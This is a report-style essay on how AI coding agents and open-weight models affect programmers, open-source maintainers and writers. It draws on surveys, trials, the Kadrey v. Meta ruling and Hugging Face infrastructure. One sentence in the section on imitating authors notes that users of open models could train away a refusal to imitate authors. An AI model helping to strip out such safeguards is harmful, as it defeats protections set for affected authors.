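METR thinks its second trial underestimates the benefit of AI. Developers had to agree to do about half their tasks without it, and more of them refused than in the first trial. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so neither trial measures what they can do in late 2026.

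Senior programmers gain more than speed. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Forty-five percent described doing familiar work faster, and 37 percent described doing work that had previously been beyond them. Another 12 percent described new kinds of work, such as building and directing AI agents.

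Experienced developers also keep the job of deciding what to build and whether it is good enough. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) examines how they use agents. All 13 developers the researchers observed controlled the design of new features themselves, and nine carefully reviewed every change, according to PPC Land. Employers still need people who can do this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent while employment of the youngest workers fell.

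Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge people can learn from books than knowledge they gain through practice. If so, senior programmers may become even harder to replace, because companies that hire fewer juniors now will have fewer experienced people to choose from in ten years. Better agents could weaken senior programmers' position by taking over more of the design and review.

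### Whether these results apply to open models

The coding tools known to have been used in these trials all ran mainly on closed models. Open models would probably affect programmers similarly, because they soon catch up on coding tests. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) reports that an open model took one month to match Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub.

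Such scores can be misleading. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. But the Copilot of 2022 is easy to match. A developer with a good home computer can now run an open model that fixes whole problems, so the 26 percent increase in output very likely doesn't depend on a closed service.

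It doesn't depend on open weights either. If every model as good as Kimi were available only through its developer's service at the same price, the shopkeeper could still build the stock-control program, the student who lets an agent write everything would still learn less, and an employer could still give routine fixes to an agent instead of hiring a graduate. These are effects of cheap AI, and open models contribute only to the extent that competition from them has made coding agents cheaper. Lower prices help the shopkeeper and may hurt the graduate.

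### How Cursor used an open model

Cursor's code editor offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell competing coding tools at low flat rates. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) argues that this left Cursor little freedom to set prices and made having its own model a strategic necessity. Anthropic had also cut off most of Windsurf's capacity, which showed that it might stop supplying a rival.

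Cursor started with an existing open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It chose this model by comparing candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their knowledge of programming and how efficiently they would run. It then trained all the model's weights further on a large collection of text, mostly code. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task several times in a copy of the Cursor editor. Software scored the attempts, and training made the more successful behaviour more likely. Cursor rewarded correct and concise code and penalised long reasoning on easy requests.

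The resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor, 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. Cursor took the test's tasks from its own engineers' work, which probably favours a model trained for the same editor. The Decoder reports that Composer 2 was much cheaper than either rival.

Cursor didn't mention Moonshot's Kimi model when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company to explain. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, replied that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. According to Dataconomy, Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used Kimi under a commercial partnership with the host Fireworks AI.

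Cursor probably couldn't have done this if Moonshot had sold Kimi only as a service. Moonshot would have had to agree to extensive retraining of its model, and the result would have stayed on Moonshot's machines. Open weights therefore strengthened Cursor's position relative to Anthropic and OpenAI. But Robinson's figure implies that Cursor used about three times as much computing power for its own training as Moonshot had used to train the base model, and few software firms could afford that.

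Cursor may also have become dependent on SpaceX, whose AI division sells the closed Grok models. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their work together. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor will train on SpaceX's hardware and is building new models from scratch. Kimi helped Cursor become less dependent on its suppliers, but SpaceX may get much of the benefit.

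### What a small software firm can do

A firm with ten programmers can't retrain a model on Cursor's scale, but it can train a small set of added numbers, buy output from a host or run a model itself. Detailed accounts of small firms that moved their coding work to local models are hard to find, so a calculation has to give some idea of the savings. The processors for Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $450,000, while the coding job described earlier costs $11 through a host. The firm would recover the price of the processors after:

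450,000 ÷ 11 ≈ 41,000 jobs

This would take about 20 months at 100 jobs a day and more than eight years at 20 jobs a day, by which time the processors would be long out of date. Electricity, servers and maintenance would add to the cost. The firm could run a smaller model on computers it already owns, but its programmers would have to do the harder jobs themselves or send them to a larger model.

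The work of adapting a model could also use up the savings. In Mozilla's survey, 18 percent of developers named each of these challenges with open models: fine-tuning, fitting a model into existing systems, and evaluating and comparing models. A large company can have one team do this work for hundreds of programmers, while a small firm has to take somebody away from paid work.

With agents, a small firm may still be able to take on projects that used to need a larger team. But its competitors can do the same, and some of its clients can now write simple software themselves. In Anthropic's data, among Claude Code users outside software whose occupation the classifiers could identify, business and finance workers were the largest group. A firm that sells small internal tools may therefore have to cut its prices. A firm that checks security, keeps systems running and takes responsibility for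 failures should be in a stronger position, since clients still need those services after building a prototype.

Privacy can still justify the cost of running a model locally. A firm might win a hospital's contract by promising that the hospital's software will never leave the building.

### Volunteers who maintain open-source code

AI coding tools save open-source maintainers time, but they can also take away the reasons to do the work. Many maintainers earn little directly from their code. They benefit when users visit their websites, ask questions and learn who wrote the software, which can lead to consulting work, job offers or sales of paid extras. If an AI agent chooses and installs the software, the user may never learn the project's name.

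*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Tailwind CSS, a popular set of tools for styling web pages. Downloads kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80 percent. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites whose users had limited access to it.

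Koren and colleagues built an economic model to see what would happen if this spread. Developers pay to create a project, find out how good it is, and share it if the expected reward exceeds the cost of publishing and maintaining it. Users choose a project and then use it either directly or through an AI agent. Agents make software cheaper to build and use, which encourages new projects. But maintainers earn only from direct users, so if a share *v* of users switches to agents, the reward per user changes to:

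new reward = old reward × (1 − *v*)

Suppose 70 percent of users switch. With the values Koren and colleagues chose, agents make each project about 1.49 times as useful and reduce the cost of developing new software by 12 percent. The maintainers' reward falls by 70 percent. To keep as many new projects starting as before, it could fall by only about 11 percent. In the long run, the number of shared projects falls by 70 percent too. Putting the same values into their formula for users' overall benefit gives:

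0.3^0.375 ≈ 0.64

Users end up 36 percent worse off despite having better tools, because there are far fewer projects to choose from and their average quality is lower.

This result depends heavily on how useful the agents are. In the same formula, the loss disappears if agents make each project about 2.2 times as useful at that level of adoption. Koren and colleagues based their lower figure on experiments with early coding assistants, including the Copilot trials, and more recent agents may well be good enough to change the result.

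The model's assumption that all income depends on direct users is also weak. Koren and colleagues note that large companies made up over 69 percent of the market for open-source services in 2022, and that organisations contribute about $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work. A project with salaried maintainers could survive losing visitors. By their calculation, though, 84 percent of a typical project's income would have to come from sources that don't depend on direct users if agents' users contributed nothing. The model also predicts more and better projects if only professional programmers use agents and everyone else keeps using software directly.

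Maintainers also lose time to bad contributions. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. An agent can write a plausible change in minutes, but a volunteer still has to read it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, estimated that 20 percent of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI output. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) cites a report that curl then stopped paying people for finding security flaws.

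Low-quality AI-generated pull requests seem to affect relatively few projects so far. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found a sharp rise from mid-2025, but in only 76 of 10,000 projects. The study counts pull requests that maintainers identified as AI slop, so it would miss any they closed without comment.

Some projects now limit who can contribute. Ghostty, a program for typing commands, automatically closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for. GitHub lets maintainers cap pull requests from outsiders or turn them off entirely. These limits give volunteers back some control over their time, but they make it harder for unknown programmers to show what they can do. Junior programmers may lose a way to build a reputation at a time when employers are hiring fewer of them.

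Closed models can cause all these problems, but open weights could make one proposed solution harder. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies share subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents use the maintainers' code, much as Spotify pays musicians. A company that runs an agent on its own servers could record that use. Someone who runs a model at home pays no subscription and needn't report anything, so maintainers would get nothing from it.

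### Whether coding models free users as well as developers

Early supporters of free software wanted to give computer users control over the programs they ran. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the free software movement failed to do this and freed developers instead. In the first decades of computing, users were often developers too. Research labs bought computers and wrote their own software, sometimes by changing source code that the manufacturer supplied. Bell Labs licensed its UNIX operating system for $150 to $800 to universities, whose programmers adapted it for their own work.

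Most people who use computers today can't program. They may legally change an open-source calendar, but that right is of little use if they can't read its code. A software company can build a product on the same code without asking permission. The practice of sharing code survived as computing changed, but it came to serve a different purpose, which Kelkar doesn't regard as a betrayal.

AI that writes code could supply the skill these users lack. A dentist could ask an agent to add text-message reminders to an open-source appointment program. Anthropic's figures suggest that people in other professions can often succeed at such tasks if they know what they want. The dentist would still need somebody to check that the change doesn't expose patients' records, and might have to make the change again when the original program is updated. The agent also can't change software that runs on another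 company's servers unless that company allows it.

Nobody could take this ability away from a dentist who runs an open model at home. But small models are better at adding a feature than at writing a whole program, so the dentist would still depend on volunteers who publish programs that others can adapt. If Koren and colleagues are right, widespread use of coding agents could reduce the number of these volunteers.

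Open weights may repeat the pattern that Kelkar describes. Cursor had the skill and money to turn Kimi into a different product, while the dentist can do little more than use the model as it comes. Kelkar was responding to Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher who considers open weights a good first step but wants a research community with its own people, data and computing power. Kelkar objects that supporters of open models agree on the means but want different things. Recht's community would make researchers more independent of the large AI companies, but the dentist would benefit more from a small, reliable model that can safely change the software they already use.

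## Who gains and who loses in creative work

Language models help weaker writers more than stronger ones, and they make it cheap to imitate a well-known author. Both effects threaten the bargaining power of people who write for a living, and closed models cause both as readily as open ones do. Open weights make a clearer difference to people who write interactive fiction for pleasure, and to authors who want to stop others from using their books.

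### What people do with open models

The fullest public figures on how people use open models come from OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service, mostly in the year to November 2025. Over that year, closed models averaged about 70 percent of weekly tokens, Chinese open models 13 percent and other open models 13.7 percent. By the end of that period, open models had about a third.

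The researchers worked from metadata, such as which model a customer chose, how many tokens it processed and what they cost, and never saw what people wrote. To label requests by subject, OpenRouter ran a random sample of about 0.25 percent of them through a Google classifier, which read up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The sample included only customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount, and the labels were consistent only from May 2025.

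By these labels, role-play made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open models processed, and programming 15 to 20 percent. In role-play, a person and a model make up a story together by speaking as its characters. If open models had a third of all tokens in the same weeks, role-play with open models came to about a sixth of everything on OpenRouter:

0.52 × 0.33 ≈ 0.17

Nearly 60 percent of role-play tokens were labeled as role-playing games, 15.6 percent as writers' resources and 15.4 percent as adult content. The web edition of *State of AI* lists adult content as a separate category, so it isn't clear whether the 52 percent includes it.

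Closed models lost their lead in role-play within about six months:

| Models | Share of role-play tokens, May 2025 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 70% | 42% |
| Open, from outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Open, from China | 8% | about 15% |

Closed models still handled most programming on OpenRouter, and over 80 percent of the tokens that Anthropic's models processed were for programming and technology. In late 2025, therefore, people who wrote interactive fiction depended much less on the leading developers than programmers did.

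### Why role-players choose open models

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for role-play because these have fewer content filters and are easier to customise. This is plausible because fiction often involves violence, crime or sex, which the operator of a closed model may block. But metadata can't show why people chose a model. Only about a seventh of role-play tokens were labelled adult, although the classifier read only the first 1,000 characters and could miss adult content later in a story.

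Price probably matters too, because long conversations use a surprising number of tokens. A model keeps no memory between requests, so chat software usually sends the whole conversation again with each new message. Suppose a story consists of 100 exchanges of 200 tokens each. The model processes:

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,010,000 tokens

The story itself is only 20,000 tokens long. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 39 cents per million tokens for one version of DeepSeek-V3 and $1.94 for Claude Sonnet 4, after discounts for repeated text. One such story every evening would cost about $12 a month with DeepSeek and $59 with Claude. A hobbyist might well care about the difference, but a firm that pays its programmers $60 an hour would not.

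Across all models on OpenRouter, however, models priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. That comparison mixes good models with bad ones, so it doesn't show how role-players would respond if one model became cheaper. It does suggest that a low price alone attracts few people.

The 52 percent is a share of tokens. Because conversations are resent, a few people with very long stories can account for many of those tokens, so the share of people who use open models for role-play could be much smaller.

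Privacy is a weaker explanation for this group. Everyone in the data sent their text through OpenRouter to a host, and the people in the classified sample had accepted a discount for sharing data. Someone who wants to keep a story private would run a model at home, where OpenRouter can't count the use. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so the study could miss much of the use of small models.

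The data also include little information about professional writing. They don't record whether a story was any good, whether anyone published it or whether its writer earned money from it. Translation was a small category, and just over half of it was labelled as foreign-language resources. Aubakirova and colleagues take this to mean that people mostly looked up or rephrased short passages, so the data are weak evidence about the prospects of people who translate novels or game scripts.

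Role-players gain from open-weight models. Anyone with a suitable computer can have as many made-to-order stories as they want without an author, publisher or shop, and no company can cut them off by retiring a model or tightening a filter. If role-players spend evenings on these stories that they used to spend on paperbacks or games, the people who write those lose part of their audience, but OpenRouter's figures can't show whether this happens.

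### Weaker writers gain the most

The best-known early experiment on AI and fiction tested AI only as a source of story ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. A random third wrote alone. The others could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

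Stories by people who could ask AI for five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. With one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 percent. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely a publisher was to develop it into a book. Writers who had AI rated their own stories no higher than writers who didn't.

Before writing, participants took a short creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from each other as possible. Those who did badly on the test gained the most from getting five ideas from AI. Their stories were rated up to 26.6 percent better written and up to 22.6 percent more enjoyable. People who did well on the test wrote highly rated stories with or without AI. With five AI ideas, the two groups received about the same ratings.

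The research review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a second experiment, by Chen and Chan, with a similar pattern. When AI wrote much of the text, skilled writers tended to stick too closely to its draft, and their work got worse. Strong writers may therefore do better using the model for criticism or ideas than letting it write the first draft.

If these results carry over to paid work, AI weakens the bargaining position of good writers even when it doesn't change their own writing. A magazine that used to receive five publishable stories a month might now receive thirty, so the five writers who were always publishable become easier to replace. The other twenty-five gain a chance to publish but are just as replaceable. The magazine gains the most, because it can choose from more stories without paying more.

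These results may not apply to professional writing. An eight-sentence story tests a writer's premise more than their ability to sustain a plot, and someone who can list ten unrelated words isn't necessarily a good novelist. Few, if any, of the participants were professionals. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026, and newer models could produce larger gains or help stronger writers too.

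### Stories that resemble one another

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories written with AI were also more alike than stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Similarity rose by about a tenth of the range among stories that people wrote alone. They compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers as a group get less variety.

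The difference is much larger when AI writes everything. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the writing of very short stories into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. For some stories a different person did each stage, and for others OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did them all. Ordinary readers rated the AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human ones 4.35. On a measure of variety, where zero means that all stories are alike, the AI stories scored 0.19 and the human ones 0.53.

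Given the same prompt, one group of people wrote a happy story about an AI becoming conscious, and another wrote about scientists who dread that moment. Two separate AI chains produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. When revising a story, people often cut or completely changed parts of it, while the model mostly reworded or expanded the existing text.

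Li and colleagues then put a person in one stage of an otherwise automatic process. When the person wrote the plan, the stories became more varied and readers still found them as creative as the fully automatic ones. When the person did the revisions, variety also rose, but the ratings fell. If publishers adopted this method, they would still need people with ideas, but far fewer to turn those ideas into prose. The test used an old model and stories of a few hundred words, so it can't show whether the same division of labour would work for a novel.

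What people are paid for also affects how similar their work is. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials in which people could use OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as they liked. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. In each trial, half the participants could earn a bonus for technical quality and half for being more original than the others.

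Most people with access to AI asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar (many stories opened with someone waking up), but people edited them heavily, and the final versions varied much more. A reward for originality clearly increased the variety of the pitches further. The stories also became more varied, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Even with this reward, people using AI wrote less varied texts than people without it. Those with more experience of AI relied on it more, and their texts were more alike.

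*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), however, reports no sign that access to AI made students' essays more uniform. The students all wrote about material the researchers gave them, which may have left less room for variety even without AI.

When much writing sounds alike, a distinctive voice becomes more valuable, but only to buyers who want one. A publisher looking for a manuscript that stands out has reason to pay more for such a voice, but a shop that needs 500 adequate product descriptions doesn't, and the people who used to write those descriptions have little bargaining power.

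All the models known to have been used in these experiments were closed, but nothing in the results suggests that an open model of equal quality would affect writers differently. Variety falls because many people use the same few models with the same default style. Open weights could reduce this loss, because people can fine-tune their own versions to write differently. Fine-tuning can also make a model imitate a particular author.

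### Imitating an author for $81

In one experiment, readers preferred AI imitations of famous authors to those by trained writers once the AI had learned from the authors' books. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. They paid the writers $75 per passage to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang.

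Three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions as the writers, with a description of the author's style and 20 sample passages. The researchers also tried Meta's open Llama 3.1 but dropped it because it followed such long instructions poorly.

The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. Each model learned to produce the author's passage from its description. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers had to imitate. Given a description of a new scene, the model wrote it in the author's style without copying sentences from the books.

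The 28 writers and 516 other readers with college degrees compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The study gives the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 8.16 here means that AI's odds of winning a comparison were 8.16 times the human's odds. Since one of the two always wins, the chance that a reader chose AI is:

√8.16 ÷ (1 + √8.16) = 2.86 ÷ 3.86 ≈ 74 percent

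The table gives all the results in this form.

| Who judged, and what | Chose AI that had only instructions and samples | Chose AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

When the AI had not been fine-tuned, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. The higher a detection program's confidence that a passage was AI-written, the less likely the writers were to choose it, and clichés explained about a sixth of that effect. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs that gave AI away, and the share of AI passages that the program detected fell from 97 percent to 3 percent.

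The median cost was $81 per author, made up of $25 per million tokens of training and $3 to generate 100,000 words. A typical author's complete works therefore came to about 3.1 million tokens:

(81 − 3) ÷ 25 ≈ 3.1

Authors who had written more were no easier to imitate, so a few novels may be enough.

Chakrabarty and colleagues compare the $81 with the $25,000 that one of their writers would charge for a 100,000-word manuscript, a saving of 99.7 percent. As they point out, the $81 covers only raw text. Somebody still has to plan the book, generate it in pieces and make the pieces fit together. If that takes 300 hours at $40 an hour, the total is about $12,100, or roughly half the writer's fee. If it takes 600 hours, the publisher saves only about $900. Models in late 2026 can write much longer coherent texts than GPT-4o, so the work probably takes fewer hours now.

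Readers might also care who wrote a book. Nobody in this experiment knew who the author was, so it can't show how many readers would refuse a novel labeled as AI-written, or how many would accept one at a third of the price.

The fine-tuning test included no open models, so the result shows what AI can do rather than what open weights add. Under the assumptions used earlier for a newspaper's model, training all of Qwen3.8-27B on the books' 3.1 million tokens would take one H100 processor about 20 minutes per pass and cost roughly $1. Cost therefore isn't an obstacle, but it is unknown whether Qwen would imitate Atwood as well as GPT-4o did.

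Open weights matter more when an author objects to being imitated. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that developers could keep copyrighted books in the training data if they made their models refuse to imitate individual authors. OpenAI could enforce this rule, at least partly, because customers fine-tune its closed models on its machines. Users might still get around the rule by rewording their requests. Users of an open model could instead train the refusal away on a rented processor, without any company knowing.

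An author can use the same method on their own books. A crime writer with twenty novels could train an open model on them and run it at home to draft the next one, without sending the manuscript to anyone. The author can then work faster, but a rival can buy the same novels and train a model on them too, so the author's work loses some of the scarcity that made it valuable.

### What the court decided about Llama

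The main American case about an open model and books is *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books without permission. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled that this training was fair use, a legal rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than it had expected. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that Meta downloaded LibGen, a large collection of pirated books, in October 2022 and decided to train on it in spring 2023, after staff had taken the question of licences to Mark Zuckerberg.

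Courts weigh four factors when they decide whether a use is fair. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarises what Chhabria concluded about each:

- The purpose of the use favoured Meta. People read books for entertainment and education, whereas Meta copied them to build a tool that can do many other things.
- The nature of the books favoured the authors, because novels and memoirs are highly expressive works, but this counted for little.
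- The amount copied favoured Meta, although it had copied whole books, because a model works better with more good text.
- The effect on the market favoured Meta, mainly because the authors had presented no meaningful evidence of harm.

Judge Chhabria found that Meta's use of copyrighted books to train Llama was commercial, even though it licensed the model for free. Meta had developed Llama for business reasons and expected to profit from it. Developers therefore can't count on releasing their weights for free to protect them from copyright claims.

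Chhabria also rejected the writers' claim that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. He reasoned that they have no legal right to control the market for training data. This part of the ruling bears most directly on bargaining power, because writers can't charge for permission they have no right to refuse.

Even with such a right, a single author would have little bargaining power. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and a novel of 130,000 tokens makes up less than one part in 100 million of that. Meta could leave the novel out and nobody would notice. Only authors acting together, or publishers with large catalogues, could withhold enough text to matter. A single author has more bargaining power when somebody fine-tunes a model on that author's complete works, because those books are then all of the new training material.

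The ruling covers only the thirteen authors, and Chhabria wrote that they "made the wrong arguments", as Publishers Weekly reports. He found the market dilution argument more promising. It holds that AI trained on books can flood the market with new books that take sales from existing ones without copying them. Chakrabarty and colleagues list what authors would have to show: that the model can write competing books, that these books compete in the same market as their own, that their sales suffer, and that the threat would be smaller if developers could not copy their books.

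The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might also write passable romances. If so, romance writers would lose sales however courts rule on training.

Chhabria expected famous authors to be fairly safe, because their readers want books by them in particular, and worried more about unknown authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree, since their fine-tuned models imitated the distinctive voices that he thought would protect famous authors. They argue that fine-tuning on one author's books to imitate that author shouldn't count as fair use. But American copyright law doesn't protect style, so an imitated author would have to base a claim on the copying done in training, which the author might never discover if it happened on a stranger's computer.

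### Settlements and cases still to come

The largest payment so far came from Anthropic, which makes only closed models. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* describes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with a class of authors and publishers. Judge William Alsup had ruled in that case that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't. Anthropic had taken at least seven million books from two pirate collections, and had also bought and scanned millions of printed books.

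The settlement therefore gives authors less power than its size suggests. Anthropic paid them because of how it had obtained the books, so a company can avoid a similar claim by buying one copy of each. The law firm Fenwick points out that Alsup also rejected the idea that competition from AI-written books counts as harm under fair use, while Chhabria accepted it in principle.

Other courts may settle that disagreement. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reports that both sides have filed their fair use arguments in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft, and that a hearing will follow. Authors themselves are divided. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, explains that Authors Alliance, a group that represents writers, opposes the market dilution theory because writers also build on earlier works, and a rule that courts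 adopt for AI could later apply to them.

A federal appeals court has ruled against a defunct legal research start-up. The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect parties in the AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The dispute over Llama also continues. Chhabria did not decide whether Meta had illegally distributed books, since the file-sharing network it used can pass pieces of a file to other people during a download. He later let the authors add a claim that Meta had contributed to infringement by others (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint*). In June 2026 the authors asked him to let them appeal the fair use ruling (MediaPost, *Authors Seek To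 Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training*, 2026). The first trial over Meta's use of pirated books, in a case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, is set to begin on May 3, 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3*, 2026).

If authors eventually win in court, open weights will limit what they can get. A court could order OpenAI to stop selling a model, and nobody outside the company would be able to use it. It could order Meta to pay damages and take Llama off its website, but the copies on other people's computers would keep working. A royalty for each use would be hard to collect, like payments to open-source maintainers, because nobody records what a local model writes.

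If developers had to pay to train on books, authors would gain bargaining power, but the leading developers could also become stronger because fewer organisations might be able to make open models. Anthropic can afford $1.5 billion, and OpenAI and Google can afford licences, but the volunteers who built BLOOM could afford neither.

### Who decides what readers see

Once anyone can produce a readable novel, readers' attention becomes the scarce resource. In a passage that Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, the U.S. Copyright Office warns that thousands of AI romances would compete with human ones for sales and make them harder to find. As the number of books grows, the shops and platforms that decide what people see first become more important.

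Suppose readers of a genre buy 100,000 copies a month from one shop, spread over 1,000 new novels, or 100 copies of each on average. Then 9,000 AI-written novels appear, and total sales stay the same. If readers buy the AI-written novels as often as the others, average sales fall to 10 copies. If the shop keeps them out of its recommendations and they get only 3 percent of sales, the original 1,000 novels still sell 97 copies each. In this example, the shop's choice of what to recommend determines whether the original novelists lose 90 percent of their sales or 3 percent.

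Music shows how this can work in practice. In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of those streams had been fraudulent. If that proportion still held, real listening to AI tracks would be as low as:

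0.15 × 1 to 3 percent = 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams

Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which must account for part of the low figure. Listeners may also prefer musicians they already know, and most of what people play isn't new. The figures can't separate these explanations, but they show that a huge supply of AI work need not attract a large audience, at least on a platform that tries to limit its reach.

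Booksellers would find it harder to do the same. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that AI-generated books have already become popular on Amazon's Kindle store, and that companies such as Sudowrite and Inkitt help people write them. In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day, which still allows each author more than a thousand a year. It also began requiring authors to disclose AI-generated text to it. Amazon has to rely on authors' honesty if detection programs miss 97 percent of prose from fine-tuned models, as one did in the experiment.

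A closed developer could keep a record of what its models write, and shops could check manuscripts against it. Nobody keeps such a record for models that people run at home. Open weights may therefore lead shops to judge the seller instead of the text, for example by favouring established publishers and authors with a long sales history. That would protect those publishers and authors and make it harder for new writers to find readers, much as open-source projects have begun to turn away programmers whom no maintainer knows.

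Writers who download a model such as Qwen and draft books at home still need Amazon or another seller to show those books to readers, on whatever terms the seller sets. Authors who can reach readers directly, through a newsletter or a subscription, depend less on those terms, but most of them built their audience before AI-written books began to appear in large numbers.

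## The companies that open models depend on to run

Writers who draft novels with a downloaded model depend on a bookseller to reach readers and on several other companies to run the model. They could replace most of these companies fairly easily. But Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI processors, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, where most people download open models. Hugging Face also employs the core developers of llama.cpp, a program that many people use to run models on their own computers. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will have a strong position at nearly every step between a model's release and its use on a home computer.

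### From a model's release to the user's screen

Suppose Alibaba releases a new Qwen model and a novelist wants to run it on a laptop using llama.cpp. Alibaba uploads the weights to Hugging Face, in files that follow Hugging Face's conventions for naming and describing them. Before llama.cpp can use the weights, a script has to convert them to a GGUF file, which also contains the information a program needs to interpret them. If the model has a new design, someone first has to add code to llama.cpp that specifies how the parts of the model fit together. Companies such as Unsloth often convert popular models and publish the GGUF files on Hugging Face.

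The novelist downloads the GGUF file through an application such as LM Studio or Ollama, both of which rely on llama.cpp. To produce text, llama.cpp sends the calculations to the laptop's processor through a backend, which is code for one kind of chip. Someone who buys output from a host doesn't have to handle files or backends but depends on the host's processors. Many programmers also send their requests through a router such as OpenRouter.

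The table draws partly on *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), a study of llama.cpp.

| Step | Who has the most control in late 2026 | How easily a user can go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Hugging Face | Easily for popular models, which other sites such as Ollama's also offer |
| File format and conversion | llama.cpp's core team, who work for Hugging Face | Anyone may use the format and the script, but a new model needs support in llama.cpp first |
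| Inference software | The same team | Other programs exist, but popular applications rely on llama.cpp |
| Chip at home | Nvidia, Apple, AMD or Intel | Only by buying new hardware |
| Chip in a data centre | Nvidia | Only by finding a host that uses other chips |
| Host | Many competing companies | Easily, if another host runs the same weights |
| Router | OpenRouter, which belongs to the payments company Stripe | Easily, by using another router or buying directly from a host |

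Chips are the hardest part to replace. A programmer can switch routers by changing a few lines of code, but a host that owns thousands of Nvidia processors would have to spend heavily to switch to AMD.

### Why openness may leave power where it was

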